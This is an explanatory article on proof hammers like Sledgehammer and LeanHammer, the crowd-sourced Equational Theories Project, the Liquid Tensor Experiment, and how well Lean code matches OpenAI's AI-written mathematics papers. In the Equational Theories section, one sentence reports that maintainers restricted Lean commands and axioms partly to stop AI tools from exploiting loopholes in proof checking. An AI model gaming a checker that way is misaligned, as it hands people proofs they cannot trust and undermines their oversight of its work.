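SPARK runs its solvers first and a person steps in when they fail, but in the proof assistant Isabelle the user starts the proof. Users write it step by step and call automated provers through Sledgehammer, a tool that comes with Isabelle, to justify the steps that look routine. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) reports that people now consider Sledgehammer indispensable.

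Much of the labour is in the routine steps. Users have to justify each one with named facts from a library that may hold hundreds of thousands, and they may be sure a step is right but not know the name of the relevant theorem. Tools like Sledgehammer are called "hammers", and HOL, Mizar, Metamath, Rocq and Lean now have them too.

### One goal from start to finish

*Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025) uses the simple goal of proving that x ≤ xⁱ for natural numbers x and i when i > 0. The user states this goal in Isabelle and types `sledgehammer`.

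Sledgehammer usually picks several hundred facts from the library that look relevant. It translates them and the goal from Isabelle's logic into the simpler languages of the external provers, then runs several provers at once. For this goal, the SMT solver veriT finds a proof using five facts. The second column shows one way to combine them (`Suc n` means n + 1).

| Fact | Use in the argument |
|---|---|
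| a ≤ 0 → a = 0 | If x is at most 0, it is 0. |
| 0 ≤ a → 0 ≤ aⁿ | In that case xⁱ is at least 0, so x ≤ xⁱ. |
| m ≰ n ↔ Suc n ≤ m | Otherwise x is at least Suc 0. |
| 1 = Suc 0 | So x is at least 1. |
| 1 ≤ a → 0 < n → a ≤ aⁿ | Since i is greater than 0, x ≤ xⁱ. |

After a prover finds a proof, Sledgehammer reruns the prover on smaller sets of facts to remove any the proof doesn't need. In an example from Bartl and colleagues, the prover E receives 512 facts and finds a proof that uses three, but only two turn out to be necessary.

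After that, Sledgehammer usually throws the external proof away and keeps only the list of facts. It passes the list to Metis, a smaller prover inside Isabelle, which searches for a proof of its own. Isabelle then repeats every step of Metis's proof through its kernel. With the five facts above, this takes 82 milliseconds, and the user can click to insert a line like this one into the file:

```
by (metis nat_1 bot_nat_0.extremum_uniqueI not_less_eq_eq
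          self_le_power zero_le_power)
```

### Nobody has to trust veriT

Isabelle takes only the names of five facts from veriT. If a bug had led veriT to "prove" a false goal, Metis would have failed to find a proof from those facts, and the user would have lost a few seconds.

The same goes for a faulty translation. Isabelle gives every expression a type, such as "natural number" or "list", and leaving types out of the translation can make the provers faster. Suppose the library contains a type with a single value, so that any two things of that type are equal. Without types, this fact becomes "any two things are equal", and a prover can derive 0 = 1. SUMO needs its type guards for the same reason. The same error may occur in Metis, which also works with incomplete type information by default. But when Isabelle repeats the proof with full types, it cannot apply the fact to numbers, so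 it does not accept 0 = 1 as a theorem.

Sledgehammer's developers once deliberately used such unsound translations. *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* (2012) says that the output cannot be trusted but "does not need to be". The default translation is now sound, according to the user's guide, *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2025).

As in Lean, the kernel accepts a false axiom, or a false lemma whose proof the user has skipped with `sorry`. If this creates a contradiction, an external prover may find it and use it to prove the goal, and Metis can then rebuild that proof. Some provers give a warning. *The Vampire Diary* lists a separate result, "ContradictoryAxioms", for cases where the premises are contradictory even without the negated goal.

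Rebuilding also loses some good proofs. Bartl and colleagues ran Sledgehammer on 5,000 goals from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection of Isabelle developments. The external provers found 3,373 proofs, and Isabelle rebuilt 3,128 of them (92.7%) directly as one-line Metis proofs. It rebuilt another 81 by other means and failed on 164, or about one in twenty. The researchers had switched off Isabelle's other proof methods, which can often rebuild proofs that Metis can't, so the normal loss is probably smaller.

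Many of the failures occur because the rebuilt proof runs too slowly. By default, Sledgehammer allows it only one second, because Isabelle reruns it every time somebody processes the file, and the Archive alone contains more than 90,000 calls to Metis. In one geometry proof, the solver cvc5 found four facts that were enough to prove the goal, but Metis timed out. When Sledgehammer also worked out which points to substitute for the variables in those facts, Metis finished in 50 milliseconds.

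### Choosing a few hundred facts

External provers slow down if they receive too many facts, so premise selection is important. Sledgehammer's older method, MePo, scores each fact by the symbols it shares with the goal and gives unusual symbols more weight. For the goal x ≤ xⁱ, a fact about powers is more likely to help than one that shares only ≤, which occurs throughout the library. MePo then repeats the process with the symbols of the facts it has just selected, so it can reach facts that have little in common with the goal. Blanchette notes that it performs poorly on goals made up entirely of common symbols. It also does not use information from earlier proofs, so it cannot favor facts that have often been useful.

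MaSh, the second method, learns from past proofs. It uses two standard statistical techniques, one of which looks for earlier goals similar to the current one and favours the facts used to prove them. *Sledgehammering Without ATPs* reports that a single prover, given at most 32 facts per goal, proved 30.1% of 1,000 goals with MePo's selection, 24.4% with MaSh's, and 32.4% with the default, which combines the two rankings.

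In Lean, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, use a small language model instead. The model turns the goal and every available fact into vectors, and the system picks the facts whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the goal's. For a goal vector u and a fact vector v, the score is

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

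Zhu and colleagues trained the model on 5.8 million pairs, each consisting of a goal and a fact from its proof. The model's first 32 choices included, on average, 73% of the facts in the human-written proof, compared with 42% for a Lean version of MePo.

The gain in finished proofs was smaller. On 500 theorems held back from training, their tool LeanHammer proved 33.3% with the new selection and 27.5% with MePo's. The two selections helped with different theorems, and together they raised the total to 37.6%. When the researchers gave LeanHammer exactly the facts from the human proofs, it proved only 43%, so better selection alone would leave more than half of the theorems unproved. Some of these use features of Lean's type system that are hard to translate, and others need induction or arithmetic that the provers behind LeanHammer don't support.

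### How often hammers succeed

The usual test is to remove the proofs from a finished library and count how many the hammer can replace. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) called the results of the first large test, by Sascha Böhme and Tobias Nipkow, "astounding". The other older figures below come from *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, and *IsarStep* (2020), which used Sledgehammer to evaluate machine-generated proof steps.

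| Year | Tool | Test set | Proved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (history) | Sledgehammer with three provers | 1,240 Isabelle goals | 48% | *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* |
| 2018 (history) | CoqHammer | Coq's standard library | 44.5% | *QED at Large* |
| 2020 (history) | Sledgehammer | 4,908 Isabelle goals | 40% | *IsarStep* |
| 2025 | Sledgehammer | 5,000 Isabelle goals | 72.1% | *Sledgehammering Without ATPs* |
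| 2025 | Sledgehammer plus Isabelle's own proof methods | the same 5,000 | 74.6% | *Sledgehammering Without ATPs* |
| 2025 | LeanHammer | 500 Mathlib theorems | 33.3% | Zhu and colleagues |

The 72.1% is about what *Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer* (Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues, 2022) had already found, so Sledgehammer seems to have improved little over the next three years. The last 2.5 points came from a different approach, which gives a few dozen selected facts directly to Isabelle's own proof methods and skips the external provers. In a formal proof of Khovanskii's theorem in combinatorics, the external provers ran out of time on a step about combining lists of elements, but the new approach proved it from a handful of library facts.

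The newest figures are for Lean. In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) connected Lean to the prover Vampire. Their tool, Vampire-Hammer, proved 96,289 (49%) of 196,083 theorems from Mathlib, with ten seconds for each. Of the theorems it proved, 21,158 were not proved by any of five other automatic tools for Lean under the same conditions. Together, the six tools proved 124,854 (64%). But Vampire-Hammer doesn't yet select premises from the whole library. In this test, every tool received the facts used in the original proof, which someone proving a new theorem wouldn't know.

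The Isabelle tests include individual steps inside proofs that a person had already broken down, while the Lean tests use whole theorems, so 72% for Isabelle against 33% or 49% for Lean doesn't show that Isabelle's hammer is better. *QED at Large* objects more generally that success on a finished library is weak evidence of success on a project still in progress. Every goal in a finished library is known to have a proof, but in a new project the user may have stated the goal wrongly or may not yet have proved a lemma it depends on.

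### When nothing comes back

The first possibility to rule out is that the goal is false. If the user forgot the condition i > 0 in the goal x ≤ xⁱ, then x = 2 and i = 0 is a counterexample, because 2⁰ is 1. Isabelle's Quickcheck looks for counterexamples by evaluating the goal on concrete values, and Nitpick searches for a small finite situation in which the goal fails. With the option `falsify` switched on, Sledgehammer can also use its external provers to try to show that the goal is false. It treats the goal as an axiom and searches for a contradiction with the library. From "x ≤ xⁱ for all x and i", a prover could derive 2 ≤ 1.

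Another option, `abduce`, uses the prover E to generate a candidate assumption that would be enough to prove the goal. For the faulty goal, a good candidate would be that i is greater than 0. But a candidate can narrow the theorem too much, as with the conditions that Kestrel's tool suggested for ACL2.

If the goal seems true, the user can state an intermediate step. *Thor* (2022) prints an Isabelle proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, in which a person wrote only the sequence of claims (b is not 0, so b² is not 0, and so on until a contradiction) and called Sledgehammer to prove each one. The skill lies in choosing steps of the right size. *IsarStep* looked at 1,125 cases in which a machine had suggested exactly the intermediate step that the human author used. Sledgehammer could prove the goal without the step in 466 cases and needed the step to succeed in only 61. In most of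 the others, it failed even with the step. Provers have improved since 2020, but one extra step is still often not enough.

By default, Sledgehammer does not use the library's induction rules, so users normally have to choose the induction themselves and call Sledgehammer on the resulting cases. ACL2, by contrast, chooses the induction automatically.

Users who suspect that a particular theorem is the key can name it:

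```
sledgehammer (add: self_le_power)
sledgehammer (self_le_power not_less_eq_eq)
```

The first command adds the fact to the usual selection, and the second restricts the provers to the two facts listed. Blanchette also recommends simplifying the goal first and, for longer proofs, lowering the number of selected facts to 25 or 50 so that the provers can search more deeply. Sledgehammer is best at short proofs that combine a few lemmas.

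### What a one-line proof hides

The Metis line for x ≤ xⁱ lists five facts but does not show how they prove the inequality. To follow the argument, a reader has to look up the facts and reconstruct something like the second column of the table above.

Sometimes the argument behind a Sledgehammer proof is far from obvious. Bartl and colleagues give an example about an ordered set with a least element ⊥ and a greatest element ⊤. Assuming that ⊥ is not less than ⊤, Sledgehammer proves that any two elements a and b are equal. It uses two facts: ⊤ is not less than any element, and an element differs from ⊥ exactly when ⊥ is less than it. The proof is much clearer with the values filled in. Applied to ⊤, the second fact and the assumption give ⊥ = ⊤. Applied to a, the first fact says that ⊤ is not less than a, so ⊥ isn't either, and the second fact then gives a = ⊥. The same steps give b = ⊥,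 so a = b.

Bartl and colleagues extended Metis to report the values it used. For x ≤ xⁱ, this also gave a shorter proof, in which Isabelle's `auto` method needed only two facts with the values filled in: x is either at most 0 or at least 1, and x ≤ xⁱ if x is at least 1 and i is greater than 0. These facts show the two cases of the argument. By default, Sledgehammer fills in values only when it couldn't otherwise rebuild the proof, because Bartl and colleagues think most users prefer the shorter line most of the time. Sledgehammer can also try to write a proof in several readable steps, but that feature is still experimental.

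Rocq users have a similar problem with proofs they automate themselves. For example, a semicolon between two tactics applies the second to every case the first produces. Shi, Torczon and colleagues interviewed 11 experienced users for *Designing Proof Deautomation for Coq*. One had to repair other people's scripts after a new version came out and said, "Just figuring out where exactly it broke was really hard." Several took their scripts apart by hand to see the intermediate steps. Another wanted to know more when a tactic solved a goal surprisingly easily, since this can mean an assumption is false.

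Shi and colleagues built a tool that takes a script apart automatically, which they call deautomation. In their example, a user changes an "if and only if" lemma into a one-way implication, and a proof that depends on it stops working:

```
induction 1; simpl; intros; try (rewrite ...); reflexivity.
```

Rocq reports an error at `reflexivity`, the last tactic. The cause is `rewrite`, which worked with the old lemma but not with the new one. The user can't see this because `try` ignores any failure inside it. After deautomation, the third of the four cases reads:

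```
- simpl. intros.
  (* tried and failed to run:
     rewrite aevalR_aeval in H, H0. *)
  Fail reflexivity. admit.
```

The comment points to the cause. `Fail` marks the tactic that reported the error, and `admit` skips the rest of the case so that the user can look at the other cases.

The tool runs the original script and builds a tree that records each tactic, the goal it worked on and the goals it left. It then reads the new script off the tree, one branch at a time. Shi and colleagues proved that the expanded script has the same effect as the original if the original succeeds. Their proof covers a simplified model of Rocq's tactic language that leaves out scripts that backtrack to an earlier choice, and they did not verify the prototype. They also report no user tests.

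Deautomation unrolls what the user wrote but leaves most built-in tactics as single steps. It would therefore reveal little about a one-line call to a search procedure like Metis, which hides the search.

### Language models and hammers

A language model can also write the intermediate steps. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), a model wrote an Isabelle outline guided by an ordinary mathematical proof, and automated provers filled the gaps. On a set of competition problems, Sledgehammer alone solved 10.4%, while the full method solved 39.3%. Removing the automated provers lowered the full method's result to 30.3%. *HybridProver* (2025) also has a model write outlines for Sledgehammer to complete.

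*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses Sledgehammer as a last resort. A language model proposes proof steps, and a search explores ways to continue. If the search runs out of time, the system ranks the unfinished goals and passes the most promising ones to Sledgehammer. Sledgehammer performs poorly on these problems on its own, but the model's steps often leave a goal simple enough for Sledgehammer to prove.

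Other systems have a model write the whole proof without a hammer. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues objected that the best of these needed thousands of attempts per theorem, while LeanHammer averaged under seven seconds on ordinary processors. Models have improved a lot since then, and the 2022 figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would gain from a hammer. A tool that either finishes a step or fails within seconds may still save an agent time, for the same reason it saves a person time.

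Language models also help build hammers. Bodingbauer and Kovács used GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 to write and refine parts of Vampire-Hammer. A bug in that code could make the tool miss proofs, but Lean's kernel would still check every proof it returned.

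## People and provers sharing one problem: the Equational Theories Project

Sledgehammer helps one person with one goal, which that person usually believes is true. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao proposed a problem with about 22 million goals, most of them false, and invited anyone to help settle them using any tools they liked. More than fifty people contributed. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that they finished on 14 April 2025, less than seven months after the launch.

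### Two questions out of 22 million

A magma is a set with one operation, written ◊, that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation doesn't have to follow any of the usual rules of arithmetic. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as x ◊ y = y ◊ x. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use ◊ at most four times, and the project gave each a number. One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. Tao's task was to decide whether the first law implies the second for all 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, with a proof in Lean for each answer.

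Take laws 999 and 86:

```
999:  x = y ◊ ((z ◊ w) ◊ (y ◊ x))
 86:  x = y ◊ (z ◊ (y ◊ x))
```

Laws 999 and 86 differ only in the middle, where law 999 has a product, z ◊ w, and law 86 has a single element, z. Law 999 therefore implies law 86 if every element is a product of two elements. This condition holds under law 999, because any x equals y ◊ (something). The prover Vampire found essentially this argument by combining law 999 with itself.

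A single magma is enough to refute an implication. Law 854 is x = x ◊ ((y ◊ z) ◊ (x ◊ z)), and law 4 is x = x ◊ y. This magma has two elements:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | 0 | 0 |
| **x = 1** | 1 | 0 |

The only product that equals 1 is 1 ◊ 0. If x is 0, the right side of law 854 starts with 0, so it equals 0 as required. If x is 1, the bracket after x must be 0. The bracket could be 1 only if y ◊ z were 1, which requires z = 0, and 1 ◊ z were 0, which requires z = 1. Since z can't be both 0 and 1, the magma obeys law 854. It violates law 4 because 1 ◊ 1 is 0.

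### Settling the easy millions

Some laws hold only in magmas with one element. For example, if a law says that x equals an expression without x in it, the expression stays the same while x varies, so all elements must be equal. A one-element magma obeys every law, so these laws imply all the others. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 are of this kind, though some are much harder to recognize than the example. They account for about 7 million of the 8.2 million true implications.

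Chaining settles many more implications, because A implies C whenever A implies B and B implies C. Reversing every product in both laws also doesn't change whether one implies the other. With these two shortcuts, only 10,657 true implications needed their own proof, and automated provers could find those proofs quickly. Prover9, an older program, can prove everything that follows from a given law within about a second, though a few laws take somewhat longer.

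For the false implications, computers worked through all 4.3 billion tables with two, three or four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of the tables refuted 13,632,566 implications, or 98.4% of the false ones. (The project's paper says 96.3%, which appears to be the share for tables with at most three elements.)

There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements, too many to try, so the participants looked at larger tables generated by simple formulas. A computer can try many such formulas without listing every table of that size. For example, let x ◊ y be the remainder when x + 7y is divided by 11. This magma obeys law 1286, x = y ◊ (((x ◊ y) ◊ x) ◊ y), but 1 ◊ 1 is 8, so law 1286 does not imply x = x ◊ x.

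By 16 October, three weeks after the launch, only 362 implications were unsettled. Ibarra Mejia and Tadipatri (2024), announcing a talk about the project for the end of that month, described it as 99.9991% complete with 20 open conjectures. That percentage leaves about 200 implications, so resolving one conjecture presumably settled several of them. Settling the remaining implications took most of the project's seven months.

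### Counterexamples that don't fit in a table

A false implication may have only infinite counterexamples, and then no search through finite tables will ever refute it.

Some infinite counterexamples are simple, including one showing that law 1648, x = (x ◊ y) ◊ ((x ◊ y) ◊ y), does not imply law 206, x = (x ◊ (x ◊ y)) ◊ y. Take the integers, and let x ◊ y be the integer one step from x in the direction away from y, or x itself if the two are equal. This magma obeys law 1648. For example, when x = 0 and y = 5, 0 ◊ 5 = −1 and −1 ◊ 5 = −2, so the right side is −1 ◊ −2 = 0, which equals x. But it violates law 206 when x = 0 and y = 1, because 0 ◊ 1 = −1 and 0 ◊ −1 = 1, so the right side is 1 ◊ 1 = 1 instead of 0.

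Laws 1648 and 206 imply each other in a finite magma because a function from a finite set to itself that reaches every element can't send two elements to the same place. On an infinite set it can. For example, halving 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on and rounding down reaches every number but sends both 2 and 3 to 1. At least 820 of the project's false implications hold in all finite magmas for similar reasons, so *Less Is More* (2026), a paper about giving these problems to language models, is wrong to say that a finite search can refute every false implication.

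For harder cases, the participants built infinite tables one entry at a time. Law 73 is x = y ◊ (y ◊ (x ◊ y)). To show that it doesn't imply x ◊ (x ◊ x) = (x ◊ x) ◊ x, they started with four entries:

```
0 ◊ 0 = 1     0 ◊ 1 = 2     0 ◊ 2 = 0     1 ◊ 0 = 3
```

These already violate the second law, because 0 ◊ (0 ◊ 0) is 2 and (0 ◊ 0) ◊ 0 is 3. To fill in a missing entry a ◊ b, they set it equal to a new element c. If b is d ◊ a, law 73 requires a ◊ (a ◊ b) to be d, so a ◊ c must also be filled in as d. Repeating this forever gives a complete table that obeys law 73, as long as no entry has to take two different values.

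That condition is the difficult part. If x ◊ y and z ◊ y were both equal to w for different x and z, law 73 would require y ◊ (y ◊ w) to equal both x and z. So the participants added a rule forbidding this, then had to show that no new entry would break it. Two such rules were enough for law 73, but for other laws each new rule could lead to another collision, and somebody had to guess a further rule to prevent it.

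Provers could test these guesses. If a prover showed that the proposed rule, together with the existing ones, implied the law the participants were trying to violate, the rule was useless. If the prover ran for a long time without a result, the participants treated the rule as probably safe and used Lean to check the finished construction.

People often missed special cases when they checked these constructions by hand, and Bolan and colleagues write that provers and Lean exposed important gaps. Petracci's *Collaboration and Innovation in the Equational Theories Project* describes errors that Lean revealed in a written proof that law 1516 does not imply law 255. About two dozen refutations each needed their own construction. The hardest refutation, which showed that law 1729 does not imply law 817, took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

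With more experience of provers, the participants might have avoided some of this work. Their searches for a finite counterexample to one implication from law 1518, x = (y ◊ y) ◊ (x ◊ (y ◊ x)), failed at first, so they used theory to construct one with 232 elements. The smallest has 15. Mace4, a program that searches for finite counterexamples, had needed more than seven hours to rule out counterexamples with 11 elements. In a finite magma, law 1518 implies that multiplying two different elements on the left by the same square, y ◊ y, never gives the same result. Adding this fact cut the time to under five minutes. Adding a known consequence of law 1518, (x ◊ x) ◊ x = x ◊ x, cut it to less than a second.

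But the slow route sometimes taught the participants more. They developed a theory of law 854 to settle its hard cases, and finite counterexamples later made the theory unnecessary. Bolan and colleagues point out that the participants would not have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first.

### The question still open

The participants also tried to settle every implication for finite magmas alone. They succeeded except for one question and its mirror image, whether law 677 implies law 255:

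```
677:  x = y ◊ (x ◊ ((y ◊ x) ◊ y))
255:  x = ((x ◊ x) ◊ x) ◊ x
```

An infinite table built entry by entry shows that the implication fails in general, but that method doesn't produce finite magmas. Bolan and colleagues suspect a finite counterexample exists. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* still listed the implication for finite magmas as undetermined in March 2026.

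Tencer, McNeil and Le Floch (2024) worked on the problem together in the project's chat forum. One evening in December, Ibrahim Tencer posted a list of magmas that obey law 677, all given by formulas like x + 7y. Douglas McNeil replied that neither Vampire nor Mace4 was much good at finding such magmas. Less than five hours after Tencer's post, Bruno Le Floch explained why no finite magma of that type could be a counterexample, so there was no need to search for larger ones.

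The participants also obtained false proofs of this implication. Prover9 lets users omit "for all", but then applies it to the whole formula. This changes the meaning of a statement such as "multiplication never merges two elements if and only if it reaches every element", where each half needs its own "for all". The false proofs were valid deductions from a premise that nobody had intended.

### Dividing the work among strangers

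The contributors included professional and amateur mathematicians, and many had never met. In an earlier project, Tao had kept a manual list of who was working on which task. This time, organizers posted tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a volunteer could claim one by leaving a comment. A program made sure only one person held a task at a time. When the volunteer submitted a solution, the system ran Lean and additional checkers on it, and a maintainer reviewed it before adding it to the shared collection.

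Nobody had to master every part of the work. One person could suggest an idea, another could write out the proof, and a third could translate it into Lean. Tsyrklevich (2024) wrote in the forum that he was out of his depth with another volunteer's tool for converting Vampire proofs. He then found that Duper, a prover that runs inside Lean, handled his test case easily. But the shared collection did not include Duper, so someone had to rewrite proofs that used it.

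A public dashboard showed how many implications were proved, conjectured or unknown, using data directly from the Lean files. On another page, anyone could enter a finite table and see which of the 4,694 laws it obeyed. If the table settled an open question, the page gave instructions for submitting it. A volunteer could therefore make a useful contribution without asking anyone whether it was new or correct.

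Because Lean checked the proofs, the maintainers didn't have to judge how reliable each contributor was. They banned a Lean command that relies on compiled code outside the kernel and used a checker that rejected unapproved axioms, partly to stop AI tools from exploiting loopholes. The formal statements were unusually easy to review, since each law is a one-line equation. Maintainers still had to review the definitions and the supporting programs, and Bolan and colleagues say the project had too few maintainers at the start. As a result, the volunteers developed a theory of "free magmas" before noticing that Mathlib already had one.

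Lean individually checked the 10,657 proofs and 586,925 refutations, about 2.7% of the 22 million answers, and ordinary programs derived the rest using chains and mirror images. Anyone who relies on the full list has to trust those programs too, because Lean would not detect an error in them. The programs apply simple rules, so other people could write their own versions and compare the results.

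### Language models then and since

Language models played a small part. They helped write the code for the project's web pages and completed lines of Lean. ChatGPT also guessed a set of rules for simplifying expressions under law 3523, x ◊ y = x ◊ ((y ◊ y) ◊ z). The rules were correct and settled every implication from that law. Bolan and colleagues found that on most of the hard cases, the models suggested nothing useful that people hadn't already thought of.

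After training on 60% of the answers, a small neural network whose only input was the text of the laws predicted answers with 99.7% accuracy. At that rate, it would make about 66,000 mistakes on all 22 million pairs, and its output does not show which answers are wrong. Such predictions could help a prover decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample first.

According to *Using Claude, ChatGPT to Formalise A Theorem About Magmas in Lean* (2025), Tao later used Claude and ChatGPT to formalize a proof that a magma satisfying x = (y ◊ x) ◊ ((x ◊ z) ◊ z) can have only one element. All known proofs had come from computers, though the project had reworked one so that people could read it. In *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), Tao announced a competition based on the project's data. In its first stage, contestants wrote short "cheat sheets" to help language models guess whether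 an implication was true. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026) describes an entry for the second stage, in which a solver must supply a proof or counterexample that the judge can check.

Constructing counterexamples still seems hard for language models. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (Zhao, 2026) presents a conventional search program that builds infinite counterexamples. The program helped identify 28 more laws, each with five uses of ◊, that allow infinite magmas but no finite ones with more than one element. The strongest language model in a related test solved none of the cases that required a construction.

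Elsewhere, models have done much better. In July 2026 the mathematician Alpöge used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes it as a function in three dimensions that sends several inputs to the same output, which means it can't be reversed, contrary to the conjecture. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the result had been verified by the next morning. Such a function, like a small multiplication table, may be very hard to find, but people can check it by calculation.

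### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

An earlier collaboration in Lean started with a finished proof. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, challenged others to formalize a theorem about "liquid vector spaces" that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem was central to a new way of combining algebra with analysis, and Scholze was not entirely sure of the proof. Johan Commelin, who led the work, feared he might spend two years on it only to hear that everybody already believed the theorem because Scholze had proved it, so he asked Scholze to say publicly why it mattered (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

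The group first formalized the statement. Commelin (2021), in *liquid tensor experiment*, then divided the remaining work into two parts that people could work on independently. The group completed the first part, the technical theorem that had worried Scholze most, in May 2021. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced the full result on 14 July 2022, a year and a half after the challenge.

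Scholze wrote in June 2021 that the proof had been correct apart from small imprecisions. One concerned a minimum that need not exist, and he thought an ordinary reader would probably have missed it. Fixing it took only minor changes, but this was the kind of oversight that had made him ask for a formal check.

Lean also helped people follow the argument. Scholze had struggled to keep all its parts in his head, as a reader would have. At each point, Lean showed what remained to be proved and which facts were available. Commelin told Scholze that he could often see only one or two steps ahead, so he formalized those and then looked at what was left to prove.

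## Does the formal statement match the paper? OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

The one-line laws of the Equational Theories Project were easy to check by eye, but many research theorems depend on long chains of definitions. AI systems now write some of those definitions as well as the proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says that about 45% of them came with some Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, he explains how to work out what such code proves.

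### One sign error, three withdrawals

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the papers form 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat OpenAI's claim as unverified until it releases the model and others can repeat the results.

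The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* mentions an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. OpenAI revised 14 other papers.

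None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Lean would not have accepted the faulty argument, but the withdrawals are only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. All three withdrawals stem from a single error, and more than half of all the papers had no Lean code, so a randomly placed error would probably have been in one of those.

Checking the papers by reading them is slow and sometimes impossible. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague could make no sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 papers in number theory, his field, and found only seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction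 Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified papers first. In August it had released ten results, each with a Lean proof, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

Lean code is most useful when a paper is unreadable. An expert who can't follow the argument can still rely on the theorem if Lean has checked a proof of it, but the expert has to know which theorem Lean has checked.

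### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero

Buzzard asks four questions about any collection of Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it: whether the formal statement matches the informal claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but answering the first takes a person who understands both Lean and the mathematics. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave responsibility for it with people.

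Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. His Lean version, with its parts in a slightly different order, is:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The first line introduces a statement, without claiming that it is true. The second says that if a natural number n is at least 3, then for all natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts the code, which means only that the symbols fit together properly. The statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A correct version has to exclude zero:

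```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ,
    a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This mistake can't do much harm, since nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A mistake that makes the theorem too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author had excluded zero but, after trying out the case n = 4, had forgotten to change it back to n ≥ 3. Fermat proved that case in the 17th century. Lean would accept his proof, and the file would then contain a checked proof of something named `FermatsLastTheorem`, because Lean doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its statement.

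Anyone who knows Lean would notice either slip in a two-line statement. Other conventions are easier to overlook. Lean takes 2 − 3 to be 0 for natural numbers, for example, so a formula with a minus sign may mean something different than it does on paper.

### Lean code for a different theorem

Buzzard says that for about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems that come with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it.

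One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, without restrictions. The conjecture is that multiplicity, a number that measures how badly a geometric object behaves at a point, cannot go down in a certain kind of extension. The main theorem in the Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that an impressive achievement in itself, but Lean has not checked the proof of the full conjecture.

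He adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It only supplied some Lean code with each paper, and his impression is that it published while some formalizations were still incomplete. Still, a reader who sees a Lean file next to a paper on Lech's conjecture could easily assume that the file proves the conjecture.

The published totals do not quite agree. If 45% of the 722 papers have Lean code, the total should be about 325 papers, but the published count of 290 is only 40%. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports a third figure from OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the "main results". The three figures may count different things or date from different days, since OpenAI said it would keep adding formalizations. If each of the 290 theorems belongs to a separate paper, removing the 38 leaves 252 papers, or 35%, in which the code at least states the main theorem.

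Even those 252 may not all match. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the papers and their Lean versions diverge "in subtle or significant ways". A reader who finds such a difference in an ordinary paper can ask the author which version is right, but that may be impossible here. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose the problems itself. Infobae reports that they told Scientific American some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them.

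### When the statement takes thousands of lines

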